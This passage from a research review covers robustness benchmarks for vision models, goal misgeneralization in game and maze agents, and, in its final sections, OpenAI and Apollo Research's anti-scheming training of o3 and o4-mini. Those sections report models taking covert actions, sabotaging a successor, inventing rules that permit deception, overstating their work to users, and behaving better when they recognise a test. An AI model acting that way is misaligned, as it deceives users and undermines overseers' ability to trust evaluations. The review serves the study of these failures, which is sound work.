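Simulated frost, which overlays a semi-transparent picture of frost on the photo, predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and fog may look moderately similar to a model. This would fit Mintun and colleagues' finding that, for augmentations, similarity inside the network mattered more than similarity in the code. Frost's advantage may also be chance. If the 26 models were independent draws, the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations would overlap considerably,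 running from about −0.05 to 0.65 for simulated fog against real fog and from 0.40 to 0.85 for frost against real fog. Snow's interval, 0.72 to 0.94, lies above that of simulated fog. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because many of the models share a backbone or an architecture.

It is also somewhat unclear which photos the single-corruption rows use. Agnihotri and colleagues label the rows as matched pairs, such as simulated snow against real snow, but *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* describes what look like the same comparisons as using ACDC as a whole. If the second description is right, the 0.867 means that simulated snow tracks bad conditions in general rather than real snow specifically.

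### Clean performance as a common cause

These correlations are all computed across finished models, so they don't measure whether a gain on simulated weather transfers to real weather. A model that is better at segmentation in general should score higher on both tests. Agnihotri and colleagues do not report the models' scores on unaltered Cityscapes photos or control for them in the correlations.

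In an invented example, five models each lose about 15 points under simulated corruption and about 30 points in real weather. The exact loss varies by model, and a model's deviation on one test is unrelated to its deviation on the other.

| Model (all figures invented) | Clean mIoU | Simulated | Real | Quirk, simulated | Quirk, real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 46 | 27 | +1 | −3 |
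| B | 65 | 46 | 41 | −4 | +6 |
| C | 70 | 61 | 40 | +6 | 0 |
| D | 75 | 56 | 39 | −4 | −6 |
| E | 80 | 66 | 53 | +1 | +3 |

The correlation between the simulated and real columns is 0.76, as high as the one Agnihotri and colleagues report. The correlation between the two columns of quirks is exactly zero. Model C performs unusually well under simulated corruption, but this doesn't improve its performance in real weather. If a new training method had given C those six points, a researcher relying on the 0.76 correlation would have expected an improvement on real roads and found none.

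The *partial correlation* measures what is left of a correlation after removing the effect of a third quantity. Write $r_{sr}$ for the correlation between simulated and real scores, and $r_{sc}$ and $r_{rc}$ for the correlation of each with clean scores. Then

$$r_{sr\cdot c} = \frac{r_{sr} - r_{sc}\,r_{rc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sc}^2)(1-r_{rc}^2)}}.$$

In the example, $r_{sc}$ is 0.884 and $r_{rc}$ is 0.857. Their product is 0.758, which equals $r_{sr}$, so the numerator is zero.

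By the same formula, clean performance would fully explain the real result if clean mIoU had a correlation of about 0.87 with each score, since $0.87^2 \approx 0.76$. That is high but plausible for this kind of data. On ADE20K, a dataset of general scenes, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports "some correlation" between clean mIoU and the worst score under corruption in its text, but describes the link as strong in its summary table.

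Other evidence suggests that clean performance isn't the whole explanation. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Kamann, 2020) found that an architectural component designed to maximize clean performance made a model markedly worse on corrupted photos. DeepLabV3, an older architecture, also generalized poorly to corruptions in the later benchmark. Brightness is usually one of the mildest corruptions, so scores under it should be close to clean scores. If they are here, the correlation of 0.27 between brightness scores and night performance means that clean performance predicts night performance badly.

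My overall reading would be that clean performance explains part of the 0.759, but how much is unknown.

 The check would be cheap, because the group has published all 6,139 evaluations behind the larger benchmark, including those on unaltered photos.

The same data could support something closer to a test of an intervention, in this case switching a model's backbone. The list includes the Mask2Former architecture with older convolutional backbones (ResNet-50 and ResNet-101) and newer transformer ones (three sizes of Swin). *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* concludes that transformer backbones do significantly better on corrupted photos. Comparing the Mask2Former versions on ACDC would show whether the switch also helps in real weather.

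### Choosing among existing models

Confounding matters much less when the only goal is to choose between existing models. If a company has a dozen segmentation models trained on Cityscapes and no photos of bad weather, the average corruption score is a reasonable guide to which model will do best in bad weather, whatever the reason for the correlation. The study supports this use, with a few limits.

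The corruption score has to predict real mIoU better than the clean score does, since the clean score takes no extra work to obtain. In the invented example, real mIoU correlates at 0.86 with clean mIoU but only at 0.76 with simulated mIoU. Agnihotri and colleagues' models also range from very weak to very strong. A correlation over such a wide range can be high even if the test can't separate the best three or four models, which are the ones a buyer would be comparing. The correlation would also be the same if every real score were 20 points lower, so it can't provide a failure rate.

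The choice of architecture may also depend on the training data, because one that copes well with corruption after training on one dataset may not do so after training on another. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* compared the same kinds of model trained on Cityscapes and on ADE20K. Clean performance on the two datasets was highly correlated, but the worst score under corruption was only weakly correlated.

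### Shifts in graded strengths

Agnihotri and colleagues used only the middle strength because earlier work had found the weakest corruptions too weak and the strongest too strong. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025), which tests image classifiers on pictures made by the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, shows that testing at a single strength can give incomplete results.

For each pair of a category and a shift, such as "red fox" and "heavy snow", they trained a small set of additional weights that pushes the generator towards the shifted version. If $\theta$ stands for the generator's own weights and $\theta_{\mathrm{LoRA}}$ for the additional ones, the generator runs with

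$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{\mathrm{LoRA}},$$

where $s$ sets the strength. At $s = 0$ the fox stands in an ordinary scene, and at $s = 2.5$ the snow is heavy. The generator builds an image in many small steps, and the extra weights stay off for the first quarter of them, so the layout remains similar as the snow deepens. The team did this for 100 ImageNet categories and 14 shifts, eight of them styles (cartoon, tattoo, sculpture and so on) and six of them weather. After automatic filters had removed pictures that no longer showed the right object, about 192,000 images remained at six strengths. These images fit neither side of the usual division, since nobody photographed the scenes and nobody altered an existing photo.

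Model rankings changed with strength for some shifts. Under the painting style, a standard vision transformer (ViT) beat the other architectures at low strength but did worse than them at high strength. Rankings also changed with strength for contrast, an ordinary ImageNet-C corruption, when the team tested it at seven strengths. Under the cartoon style, the order stayed the same at every strength. Averaged over all 14 shifts, a ResNet-50 and a large version of the transformer DeiT3 both scored 91% without a shift, and 72% and 80% respectively at the strongest setting.

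Unlike Agnihotri and colleagues, Dünkel and colleagues checked the influence of clean accuracy, and controlling for it changed some conclusions. Larger models were more robust, but within the DeiT3 family this advantage disappeared after the correction. DeiT3 also had a better robustness score than ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, before the correction, but ConvNeXt's was better afterward.

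Dünkel and colleagues compared their generated weather with real weather using OOD-CV, a set of photos of ten kinds of object. A ResNet-50 trained on OOD-CV's training photos correctly classified 68.4% of the 500 real bad-weather photos. On generated snow, rain and fog, its accuracy stayed near 95% up to a strength of 1.5 and then fell, but remained above 68.4%. They attribute the gap to other problems in the real photos, such as low image quality and partly hidden objects. This is plausible, and their example photos support it, but generated weather may also be easier than real weather. Either way, testing on the generated images greatly overestimated accuracy on these photos. The results for separate kinds of weather are less certain, since only 24 of the real photos showed fog.

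One way to make simulated weather more realistic is to match it to measurements of real weather. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, does this for rain and snow by keeping selected appearance statistics within the range observed in real photos. According to the paper, this matching doesn't test whether robustness rankings carry over to real weather.

*CNS-Bench* also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of generated images and ordinary ImageNet training photos, then tested it on ImageNet-R, a collection of art renditions.

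| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-R | 27.34% | 37.57% |
| Ordinary ImageNet photos | 80.15% | 78.11% |

Accuracy on the renditions rose by 10.2 points while standard accuracy fell by 2.0, so higher standard accuracy can't explain the gain. This comparison of one network before and after a change is better evidence of transfer than the correlations above. A ResNet-50 gained about as much from DeepAugment and AugMix together, although it started from a higher accuracy.

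It is less clear how far the result generalizes. The team modelled its eight styles mainly on ImageNet-R, so the training images closely resembled the test images. Stable Diffusion, like CLIP, was trained on web images, and fine-tuning on its output may have transferred some of what it learned about drawings to a network trained mostly on photos. The comparison also lacks a control network fine-tuned on generated images without any shift, which would show how much the styles contributed. Six of the 14 shifts were weather, but the reported test covers only renditions and ordinary photos, so it doesn't show whether training on generated snow helps a model in real snow.

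## Game and maze tests of which goal an agent learned

In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. Researchers usually study it in simple video games and mazes. A program generates the levels, so researchers can change one feature and hold the rest fixed.

### The moved coin in CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure whether agents can play levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left of each level and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The level ends if the character hits an obstacle or 1,000 steps pass, and only the coin earns a reward. CoinRun measures performance on new levels well, but it can't show which goal an agent has learned, because "get the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" require the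 same moves in every level and earn the same reward.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, describes an experiment that separates these goals. The team trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agent still avoided obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, so its reward was low.

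An agent that runs to the end of a level might have been heading for the end wall or simply moving right. To test this, the team built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so its goal was closer to "move right". The agent's network also contains a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the learning of the part that chooses moves. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference to them. The two parts had learned different proxy goals, so inferring the agent's goal from its critic would have led to wrong predictions about its behaviour.

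Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it in the test, and changing a larger share of levels helped more. A few such levels were enough because they were the only ones where an agent could miss the reward by running to the end.

A similar change helped more slowly in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the mouse went to that corner in the test wherever the cheese was. The team then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer predicted the reward perfectly.

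### Coins collected by accident

An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the moved coin on its way, so getting the coin does not by itself show that the agent was seeking it. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports results for an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end. The agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. *CoinRun* attributes the 3.63-point difference to ordinary skill, such as avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving to the right, past it.

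Langosco and colleagues dealt with the same problem by calculating how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. They also counted capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, separately from misgeneralization, in which it missed the moved coin but reached the end of the level. They measured capability on levels like those in training. Even agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end misgeneralized a little less often than the invisible-coin baseline, so the coin may have slightly influenced where they went.

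The team also proposed a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed. It compares the probability that an agent pursuing some goal would take a given path through the environment with the probability that a mechanism following fixed rules would take it. In a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong place came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for a path that broke down when the starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and it requires a list of possible goals with a probability for each. Later experiments mostly rely on simpler counts.

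### An agent that kept collecting shields

A shift can also arise without anyone moving an object. In the Monster Gridworld of *Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah, Varma and colleagues, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. Shields earn no points, so the agent should collect them while monsters remain and then switch to apples.

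The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps and tested it on episodes of 200. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so "prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" work about equally well in training. In the longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and still preferred shields to apples. Its behavior fell between the two goals. It collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200 steps, but it did not ignore apples altogether. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost identically to the one trained on 200.

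Shah and colleagues designed this example to produce the failure, but they also describe a failure in an agent built for another purpose. That agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it often had a partner bot that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe its own rewards. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. The training environment happened to contain the cue that caused this failure, but researchers still had to build the misleading partner to expose it.

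Shah and colleagues say their examples don't provide much information on how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice, because they designed many of the examples to show it.

### Training on levels with high regret

Randomizing the coin's position works if someone already knows that the position matters. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a method that automatically searches for the informative levels.

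They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still do badly on the intended goal. Let $\alpha$ be the share of such levels in training. Ordinary training maximizes average reward over the training levels. If rewards per level run from 0 to 1, an agent that always follows the proxy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing one, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so suppose it may stop at any agent whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Then if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can stop at an agent that follows the proxy everywhere. With 1% distinguishing levels and a tolerance of 2%, training could stop at an agent that ignores the intended goal completely. That agent would fail in most situations if most of the situations it met in use were distinguishing.

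The alternative is to train on *regret*, the gap between the agent's expected reward on a level and the best that any agent could achieve there. For an agent with policy $\pi$ (its rule for choosing actions) on level $\theta$, the regret is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V$ is expected reward. *Minimax regret* means minimizing the largest regret that an adversary, another part of the training program, can cause by choosing the levels. An agent that follows the proxy has high regret on distinguishing levels even if they are very rare, so the adversary would keep choosing them until the agent learned the intended goal.

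Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works in an idealized setting. If the agent can see everything relevant about a level, some policy has zero regret in every level. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of levels, including the mixture it meets in use. The guarantee covers only levels the adversary can choose, and it weakens if the agent can't see something relevant about the level.

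Choosing levels by low reward would not work as well, because the adversary could pick mazes where walls completely block off the cheese. No agent can score in those mazes, so training on them would teach nothing. Their regret is zero, so an adversary that selects for high regret avoids them. When the team trained for worst-case reward instead, the agents did not perform capably in any levels.

In practice, the program can only approximate the adversary. The simpler of the two methods that the team tested, called PLR⊥, repeats three steps:

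1. Generate new levels from the training mixture, let the agent play them, and estimate its regret on each.
2. Keep the levels with the highest estimated regret in a buffer of 4,096.
3. Train the agent on levels from the buffer and update their regret estimates.

The other method, ACCEL, also makes twelve small random edits to levels it has just used, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. It keeps the edited levels that have high regret. In the main experiments, these edits could create new distinguishing levels only from existing ones.

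Regret is hard to estimate because it depends on the best possible reward on a level, which is usually unknown. The practical estimator instead uses the highest reward the agent has achieved on that level. For comparison, the team also calculated regret exactly by solving each maze with a graph algorithm.

### Results against domain randomization

The team compared these methods with *domain randomization*, which trains on fresh levels drawn from a fixed mixture. They built three kinds of maze and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for reference. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, and the mouse can learn to look for the dish instead. The third has keys and chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. Ordinary levels have three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key makes sense,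 while distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests.

Agents trained with domain randomization misgeneralized in the corner and keys mazes until about 10% of training levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. For the dish, 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had found 2% sufficient in CoinRun but did not test smaller shares.

In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret performed best, remaining robust in all three mazes at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. PLR⊥ with estimated regret was generally the weakest of the regret-based methods.

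The keys maze was an exception, because ACCEL with estimated regret did worse there than domain randomization. Chests are scarce in distinguishing levels, so an agent rarely gets a high reward in them by chance, and the estimator underestimates the reward that was possible. The adversary found no more distinguishing levels than the training mixture already contained. The flexibility that made ACCEL strong in the other mazes seems to have made it worse in this one.

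When the training mixture contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL still worked if the team allowed edits that moved the cheese or changed the numbers of keys and chests. This is encouraging for the search method, but someone had to supply edits that could produce distinguishing levels. The method also needs a reward signal that favours the intended goal in those rare levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that real reward functions may be wrong there.

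The team placed the cheese in each of 122 positions in turn in a single corner maze. Better methods and more distinguishing levels generally let the mouse find it in more positions, but even some agents that did well on average had "blind spots", positions where they failed to get the cheese.

### Checking for a wrong goal

Low reward on distinguishing levels could mean only that the mouse navigates badly, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measured reward on ordinary levels, which was high for almost all training mixtures. They then scored the agents on the distinguishing levels as if the proxy had been the goal, though no agent trained on these scores. In the corner maze, the mouse earned a point the first time it reached the corner, and in the dish maze it earned one for reaching the dish.

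Proxy scores tended to be high where true scores were low, because an agent that collected little cheese often reached the corner or the dish instead. A mouse that can cross an unfamiliar maze to an empty corner could probably have reached the cheese too, so its low reward reflects a wrong goal rather than incompetence. The check is less direct for keys, because the researchers found no simple proxy reward. Instead, they counted the keys the mouse was carrying. A level with three chests never requires more than three keys, so carrying more than three suggests that the mouse was collecting keys for their own sake.

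The check works only if researchers have named the proxy goal. An agent that pursued a third goal nobody had thought of would score badly on both measures and look incompetent.

### Forecasting a goal from training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether one can predict an agent's goal from its training. Their agents learned to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in mazes of eight by eight squares. Some agents trained on one such object and others on two in succession. Brown and Young trained 108 agents this way for their main analysis, then trained more with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, bringing the total to 298.

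Brown and Young tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first. Training had never rewarded a choice between two unfamiliar objects, so the choices could have been erratic. To check, they scored the objects separately for each agent, using a method similar to chess ratings and three quarters of the agent's pairs. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

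That figure shows that the agents' preferences were consistent. It does not measure a forecast from training history, because the scores come from the same agent's other choices. The forecasting method, *latent policy gradients*, uses only a description of the training. It represents an agent by ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. An object's value is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w,$$

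where $\phi$ marks the object's colour and shape, $w$ holds the ten numbers, and $S$ is a table that determines how strongly training on one feature affects another. The predicted odds of choosing one object over another are $e^{v_1 - v_2}$, and doing nothing has a value of zero. Simulated training raises the value of the rewarded object until it reaches a fixed level. The method fits $S$ and two other constants, 57 numbers in all, to the choices of many agents, and then uses the same 57 numbers for every agent.

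Suppose an agent trained only on red crosses meets a blue cross and a red ring. With the published constants, the blue cross has a value of about 0.57 and the red ring about −1.34. The agent is predicted to reach the blue cross first in 58% of episodes, the red ring first in 9%, and neither in 33%. It should follow shape over colour because the cross shape is the strongest feature in the fitted table.

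On the data used to fit the constants, the forecasts had the right direction for 87.71% of pairs. This falls to 79.03% when episodes in which the agent reached neither object are left out and the rest are rescaled. Rescaling can't change which object has the higher forecast, so the gap presumably comes from near-ties. An agent that seldom reaches either object may seem indifferent until its few choices are rescaled.

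Brown and Young report a loss of 0.153 on training histories left out of the fit, compared with 0.368 for guessing all three outcomes equally often. A perfect forecast would have a loss of zero. When they fitted the method only to agents with one training stage and forecast the agents with two, the loss was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing.

The forecasts also cover only one family of mazes. Every agent had the same type of network and the same training algorithm, and Brown and Young trained each one only once, so they can't separate the effect of its training history from luck. The method also captures little of the effect of training order. Brown and Young found that reversing two training stages could change an agent's preferences considerably, but a version of the method that ignored order did nearly as well (0.155 on the histories left out).

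The earlier maze experiments gave a different result, which suggests that such findings may not generalize far. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour over shape, whereas Brown and Young's agents mostly followed shape. The studies used different objects, networks and training, any of which could explain the difference.

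### Where the analogy with image tests holds

Results from these tests warrant caution because the tests resemble synthetic image tests in a few ways. The experimenter chooses the factor that changes, such as the position of a coin, and when training includes levels with that change, the same generator usually makes both the training and test levels. An agent trained on randomly placed coins has therefore practised the test, much as the network that Taori and colleagues trained on corruptions had practised the corruption test. Almost none of that network's gain on the corruption test carried over to the photos in ImageNetV2.

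The design of an environment can also exaggerate misgeneralization. In the dish maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues encoded the dish's position six times in the mouse's observations and the cheese's position only once, to get a clearer case of misgeneralization. This is a sensible way to study the failure, but it makes the maze a poor guide to how often the failure occurs.

Gains also varied between similar-looking environments. Domain randomization needed ten times as many distinguishing levels in one maze as in another, and ACCEL with estimated regret beat domain randomization in one maze but did worse in the other. If a method's advantage can disappear between two mazes by the same researchers, we can't assume without evidence that it will carry over to real tasks.

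The best-known negative results on images are a poor guide to game and maze tests. ImageNetV2 contains hardly any misleading cues whose correlation with the label reverses, and accuracy on the original ImageNet test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly.

When the coin moves, a cue that was perfectly reliable in training becomes wrong. Among the image and classifier studies, the closest match is Sanyal and colleagues, who found that the link between standard and shifted accuracy broke down or reversed. Miller and colleagues found the usual link on many datasets, but those datasets are not good evidence about what happens when a shortcut fails.

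Art renditions may be a better comparison than ImageNetV2, because training on scrambled textures helped with them but not with French storefronts. If goals behave similarly, training that makes position unreliable should help wherever position is the proxy but do little for an agent that has learned to follow a partner. Searching for high-regret levels could work for more proxies, because it doesn't require knowing the proxy in advance, but it can find only levels that its generator or edits can produce. This argument is by analogy, and the maze experiments do not test it, because each trains and tests on the same proxy.

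### An effective robustness for goals

Effective robustness can be adapted to goals if the baseline controls for competence. Let $c(f)$ be the share of ordinary levels that agent $f$ completes and $p(f)$ the share of levels in which it collects a moved coin. Let $b(c)$ be the share that an agent of competence $c$ would collect if it ignored the coin and merely ran into it sometimes. Then

$$\rho_{\text{goal}}(f) = p(f) - b(c(f)).$$

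In the invented example below, an agent that ignores the coin hits it in 60% of the levels it can complete, so $b(c) = 0.6c$.

| Agent (all figures invented) | Ordinary levels completed | Moved coin collected | Expected if it ignored the coin | $\rho_{\text{goal}}$ in points | Change in coins from plain agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain agent | 90% | 54% | 54% | 0 | – |
| Trained for longer | 95% | 57% | 57% | 0 | +3 |
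| Trained with some random coins | 80% | 72% | 48% | +24 | +18 |
| Smaller network, some random coins | 50% | 40% | 30% | +10 | −14 |

With longer training, the agent collects three more coins per hundred levels, about the size of the real gap between 59.13% and 55.50%, but its goal hasn't changed. The smaller network collects fewer coins than the plain agent but pursues them more. It lacks skill, which more training on obstacles might fix. As with photos, a useful intervention should have positive values in both of the last two columns.

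The baseline $b$ could come from ordinary agents tested at different stages of training, which would give a curve like the one Taori and colleagues fitted. This works only if the ordinary agents all learned the same proxy, because deviations from a curve that averages over agents with different goals would be hard to interpret. Langosco and colleagues report that their agents behaved consistently across repeated training runs, so this condition may hold for CoinRun.

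The number of ordinary levels an agent completes may also overstate its competence on the changed ones. A coin on a high platform may require a jump that the agent never had to learn, and failing to reach the coin would then look like indifference to it. The proxy scores of Abdel Sadek and colleagues help because they measure skill on the changed levels.

Shah and colleagues suggest varying, at test time, the features that stayed fixed during training, and estimating what fraction of them leads to goal misgeneralization. This would be more systematic than testing a single proxy chosen because it fails, since it would sample the possible proxies. It would also make results from different games easier to compare, but the results would still only describe games. None of the experiments with coins, mazes, monsters or partner bots scores the same training methods both in a testbed and on the shifts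 that a deployed agent meets, so none of them measures whether a gain transfers to real use.

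## Alignment training of language models tested on unfamiliar tasks

Two experiments with large language models tested whether a training method still helps on a different kind of task, which none of the maze and game experiments did. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained models on a narrow set of tasks, then scored them on a much wider set and on chats modelled on real use. Anthropic took a model that had learned to misbehave, gave it safety training in a chat format, and scored it in chats and on *agentic* tasks, in which a model carries out several steps on its own with tools such as a file system or an email account.

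### Training against covert actions

*Scheming* is the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's developers did not intend. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk on the first experiment, Hobbhahn (2025) explained that current models don't pursue such goals consistently, so the team measured a simpler behaviour, *covert actions*. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. A typical test is a scenario of perhaps five to ten steps in which hiding something would help the model reach a goal. In one, a model must grade a record of its own earlier work, in which it deliberately underperformed, and an honest grade would count against it.

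The team started from o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models that write out their reasoning (a *chain of thought*) before they act. Both had already gone through OpenAI's ordinary alignment training. The team added *deliberative alignment*, which teaches a model to recall a written specification and reason from it. The specification for this experiment is between half a page and a page long. Its first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Other rules require the model to treat doubtful cases as violations, report violations, and, if it can't comply, refuse openly and alert someone. The specification makes no exceptions for unfamiliar situations.

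Hobbhahn describes the training in four steps:

1. Put the specification in the prompt and let the model attempt the training tasks.
2. Keep only the attempts in which the model took no covert action and also reasoned from the specification.
3. Train the model to imitate these attempts with the specification removed from the prompt, so that it learns to bring up the rules by itself.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning on similar tasks, rewarding only the model's actions. The team left the reasoning out of the reward because a model could otherwise learn to write whatever reasoning the grader approves of.

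The training tasks covered only one kind of covert action, secretly breaking a rule. Each gave the model a job that it could finish only by breaking a stated rule. Before the training, the models often broke the rule and kept quiet. The training rewarded them for refusing and telling someone. A model could have earned this reward by refusing everything, so the team mixed in nearly identical tasks that could be completed within the rules. By the end of training, covert actions on the training tasks had fallen to about zero.

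### Twenty-six tests unlike the training tasks

Machine-learning experiments usually draw training and test cases from the same source. The team instead used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, and counted them as out of distribution because their builders, methods and intended uses differed from those of the training environments. The evaluations cover sabotage, reward hacking, deliberate underperformance and misstated facts, in software work, company settings and game-theoretic problems. The separation was probably incomplete, since Apollo Research led the evaluations and also built training environments.

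Covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% of cases for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The training transferred much better than corruption training did in the image experiments, where most networks became robust only to the corruptions they were trained on. One plausible reason is that a written rule can cover situations that look nothing alike, whereas training on noisy photos provides no such rule. Consistent with this, o4-mini cited the specification in its reasoning in 81.5% of cases after training, although the specification was no longer in the prompt.

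About six staff members spent several days reading the chain of thought behind every flagged case, and counted only those in which the model unambiguously reasoned its way to a deception. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser count would roughly double every rate, which would leave the proportional reduction about the same.

Some of the remaining cases are serious. Sometimes the model never mentioned the specification, sometimes it cited a rule and then broke it, and very rarely it invented a rule that allowed the deception.

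Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports two further tests of this training. In the first, the team trained a copy of o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor, then applied the anti-scheming training. This largely suppressed the hidden goal, but deliberate probing still found cases of covert sabotage. In the second, the team took the o4-mini that had received anti-scheming training and trained it further in skills such as coding, using more than 100 times the computing power of the anti-scheming stage. Its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%, and the share of cases in which it cited the specification fell from 81.5% to 65.8%.

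### A smaller reduction on production-like chats

OpenAI also ran an internal test called Chat Deception, built from conversations that represent real use of its products. A typical failure is a model claiming to have improved a user's code when it hasn't. OpenAI does not name the model it tested. The table compares the result with those from the 26 evaluations. Its last column gives the odds of misbehaviour before training divided by the odds afterwards, which puts the changes on the same scale as the logit plots used for images.

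| Test | Before | After | Fall in points | Share removed | Odds divided by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covert actions, o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% | 12.6 | 97% | 37 |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 8.4 | 97% | 32 |
| Chat Deception | 31.4% | 14.2% | 17.2 | 55% | 2.8 |

Deception fell by the most percentage points on the chats, the largest drop of the three, because it was so common there to begin with. The proportional drop was far smaller, a factor of about 2 compared with about 30. Proportional drops are the better guide to whether the training fixed the problem, and the training left almost half of the deception on the chats in place.

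OpenAI cautions that the two kinds of test use different methods, so the reductions aren't directly comparable, and says it doesn't fully understand why the reduction on the chats wasn't larger. The strict count for covert actions may explain part of the difference if the chat test had a looser standard. The tests also cover different behaviour. A model that overstates what it has done may be careless or eager to please, and may not see a conflict with a rule that would prompt it to recall the specification. OpenAI puts forward a different explanation, that the model notices it is in a test.

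Chat Deception is closer to natural data than anything in the maze experiments, but it isn't strictly a natural shift. According to Hobbhahn, the researchers took real cases of a model being deceptive and turned them into test environments. ImageNet-A was selected in a similar way, by keeping only photos that one network got wrong. The 31.4% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often users met a deceptive answer.

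### When a model recognises the test

An image classifier may have been trained on images like the test images, as CLIP was with drawings, but a ResNet doesn't treat a photo differently because it belongs to a benchmark. A language model can infer from the scenario that its honesty is being tested and adjust its behaviour. Hobbhahn points out that two policies would both carry over from the training tasks to the 26 evaluations: not deceiving, and not deceiving when the situation looks like a deception test. Only the first would help in real use. Adding more test scenarios doesn't distinguish between the two policies if the model can recognise all of them as tests.

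The team first counted how often a model stated in its chain of thought that its alignment or honesty was being tested. They did not count vaguer remarks, such as that the situation might be a simulation. After the anti-scheming training, the share rose from 2.3% to 4.5% of cases for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. For an experimental OpenAI model that had capability training but no safety training, it rose from 2.0% early in the run to 20.6% late in the run. Models therefore seem to learn to recognise tests largely through ordinary training.

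To find out whether greater awareness of being tested had caused the rise in honesty, the team edited o3's reasoning directly. In one experiment, it removed remarks about being tested from chains of thought that contained them and let the model continue. The rate of covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. In the other, it inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none, and the rate fell from 24% to 18%. Recognising a test therefore makes covert actions less likely but doesn't eliminate them.

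How much of the gain could this explain? Write $a$ for the share of test cases that the model recognises as tests, $c_A$ for its rate of covert actions in those cases, and $c_U$ for its rate in the others. The measured rate is

$$r = a\,c_A + (1-a)\,c_U.$$

Ordinary users are mostly not testing the model, and Hobbhahn says that models voice suspicion that they are being tested much less often in real use, so $c_U$ matters most there. Training can lower $r$ by making the model more honest everywhere, by raising $a$, or by lowering $c_A$ alone.

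A rise in $a$ alone can't account for the result. In the two experiments on o3, recognition cut covert actions by a quarter to a half. Even at the upper end of that range, a model with a 13% rate that came to recognise every test would still have a rate of about 7%, well above the 0.4% measured after training. Voiced recognition is also too rare to explain the whole fall. After training, o3 mentioned a test in 4.5% of cases. If all of those would otherwise have ended in a covert action, they would explain about a third of the 12.6-point fall. The same extreme assumption would explain about two thirds of o4-mini's 8.4-point fall. Hobbhahn also thinks awareness very likely can't explain the whole gain.

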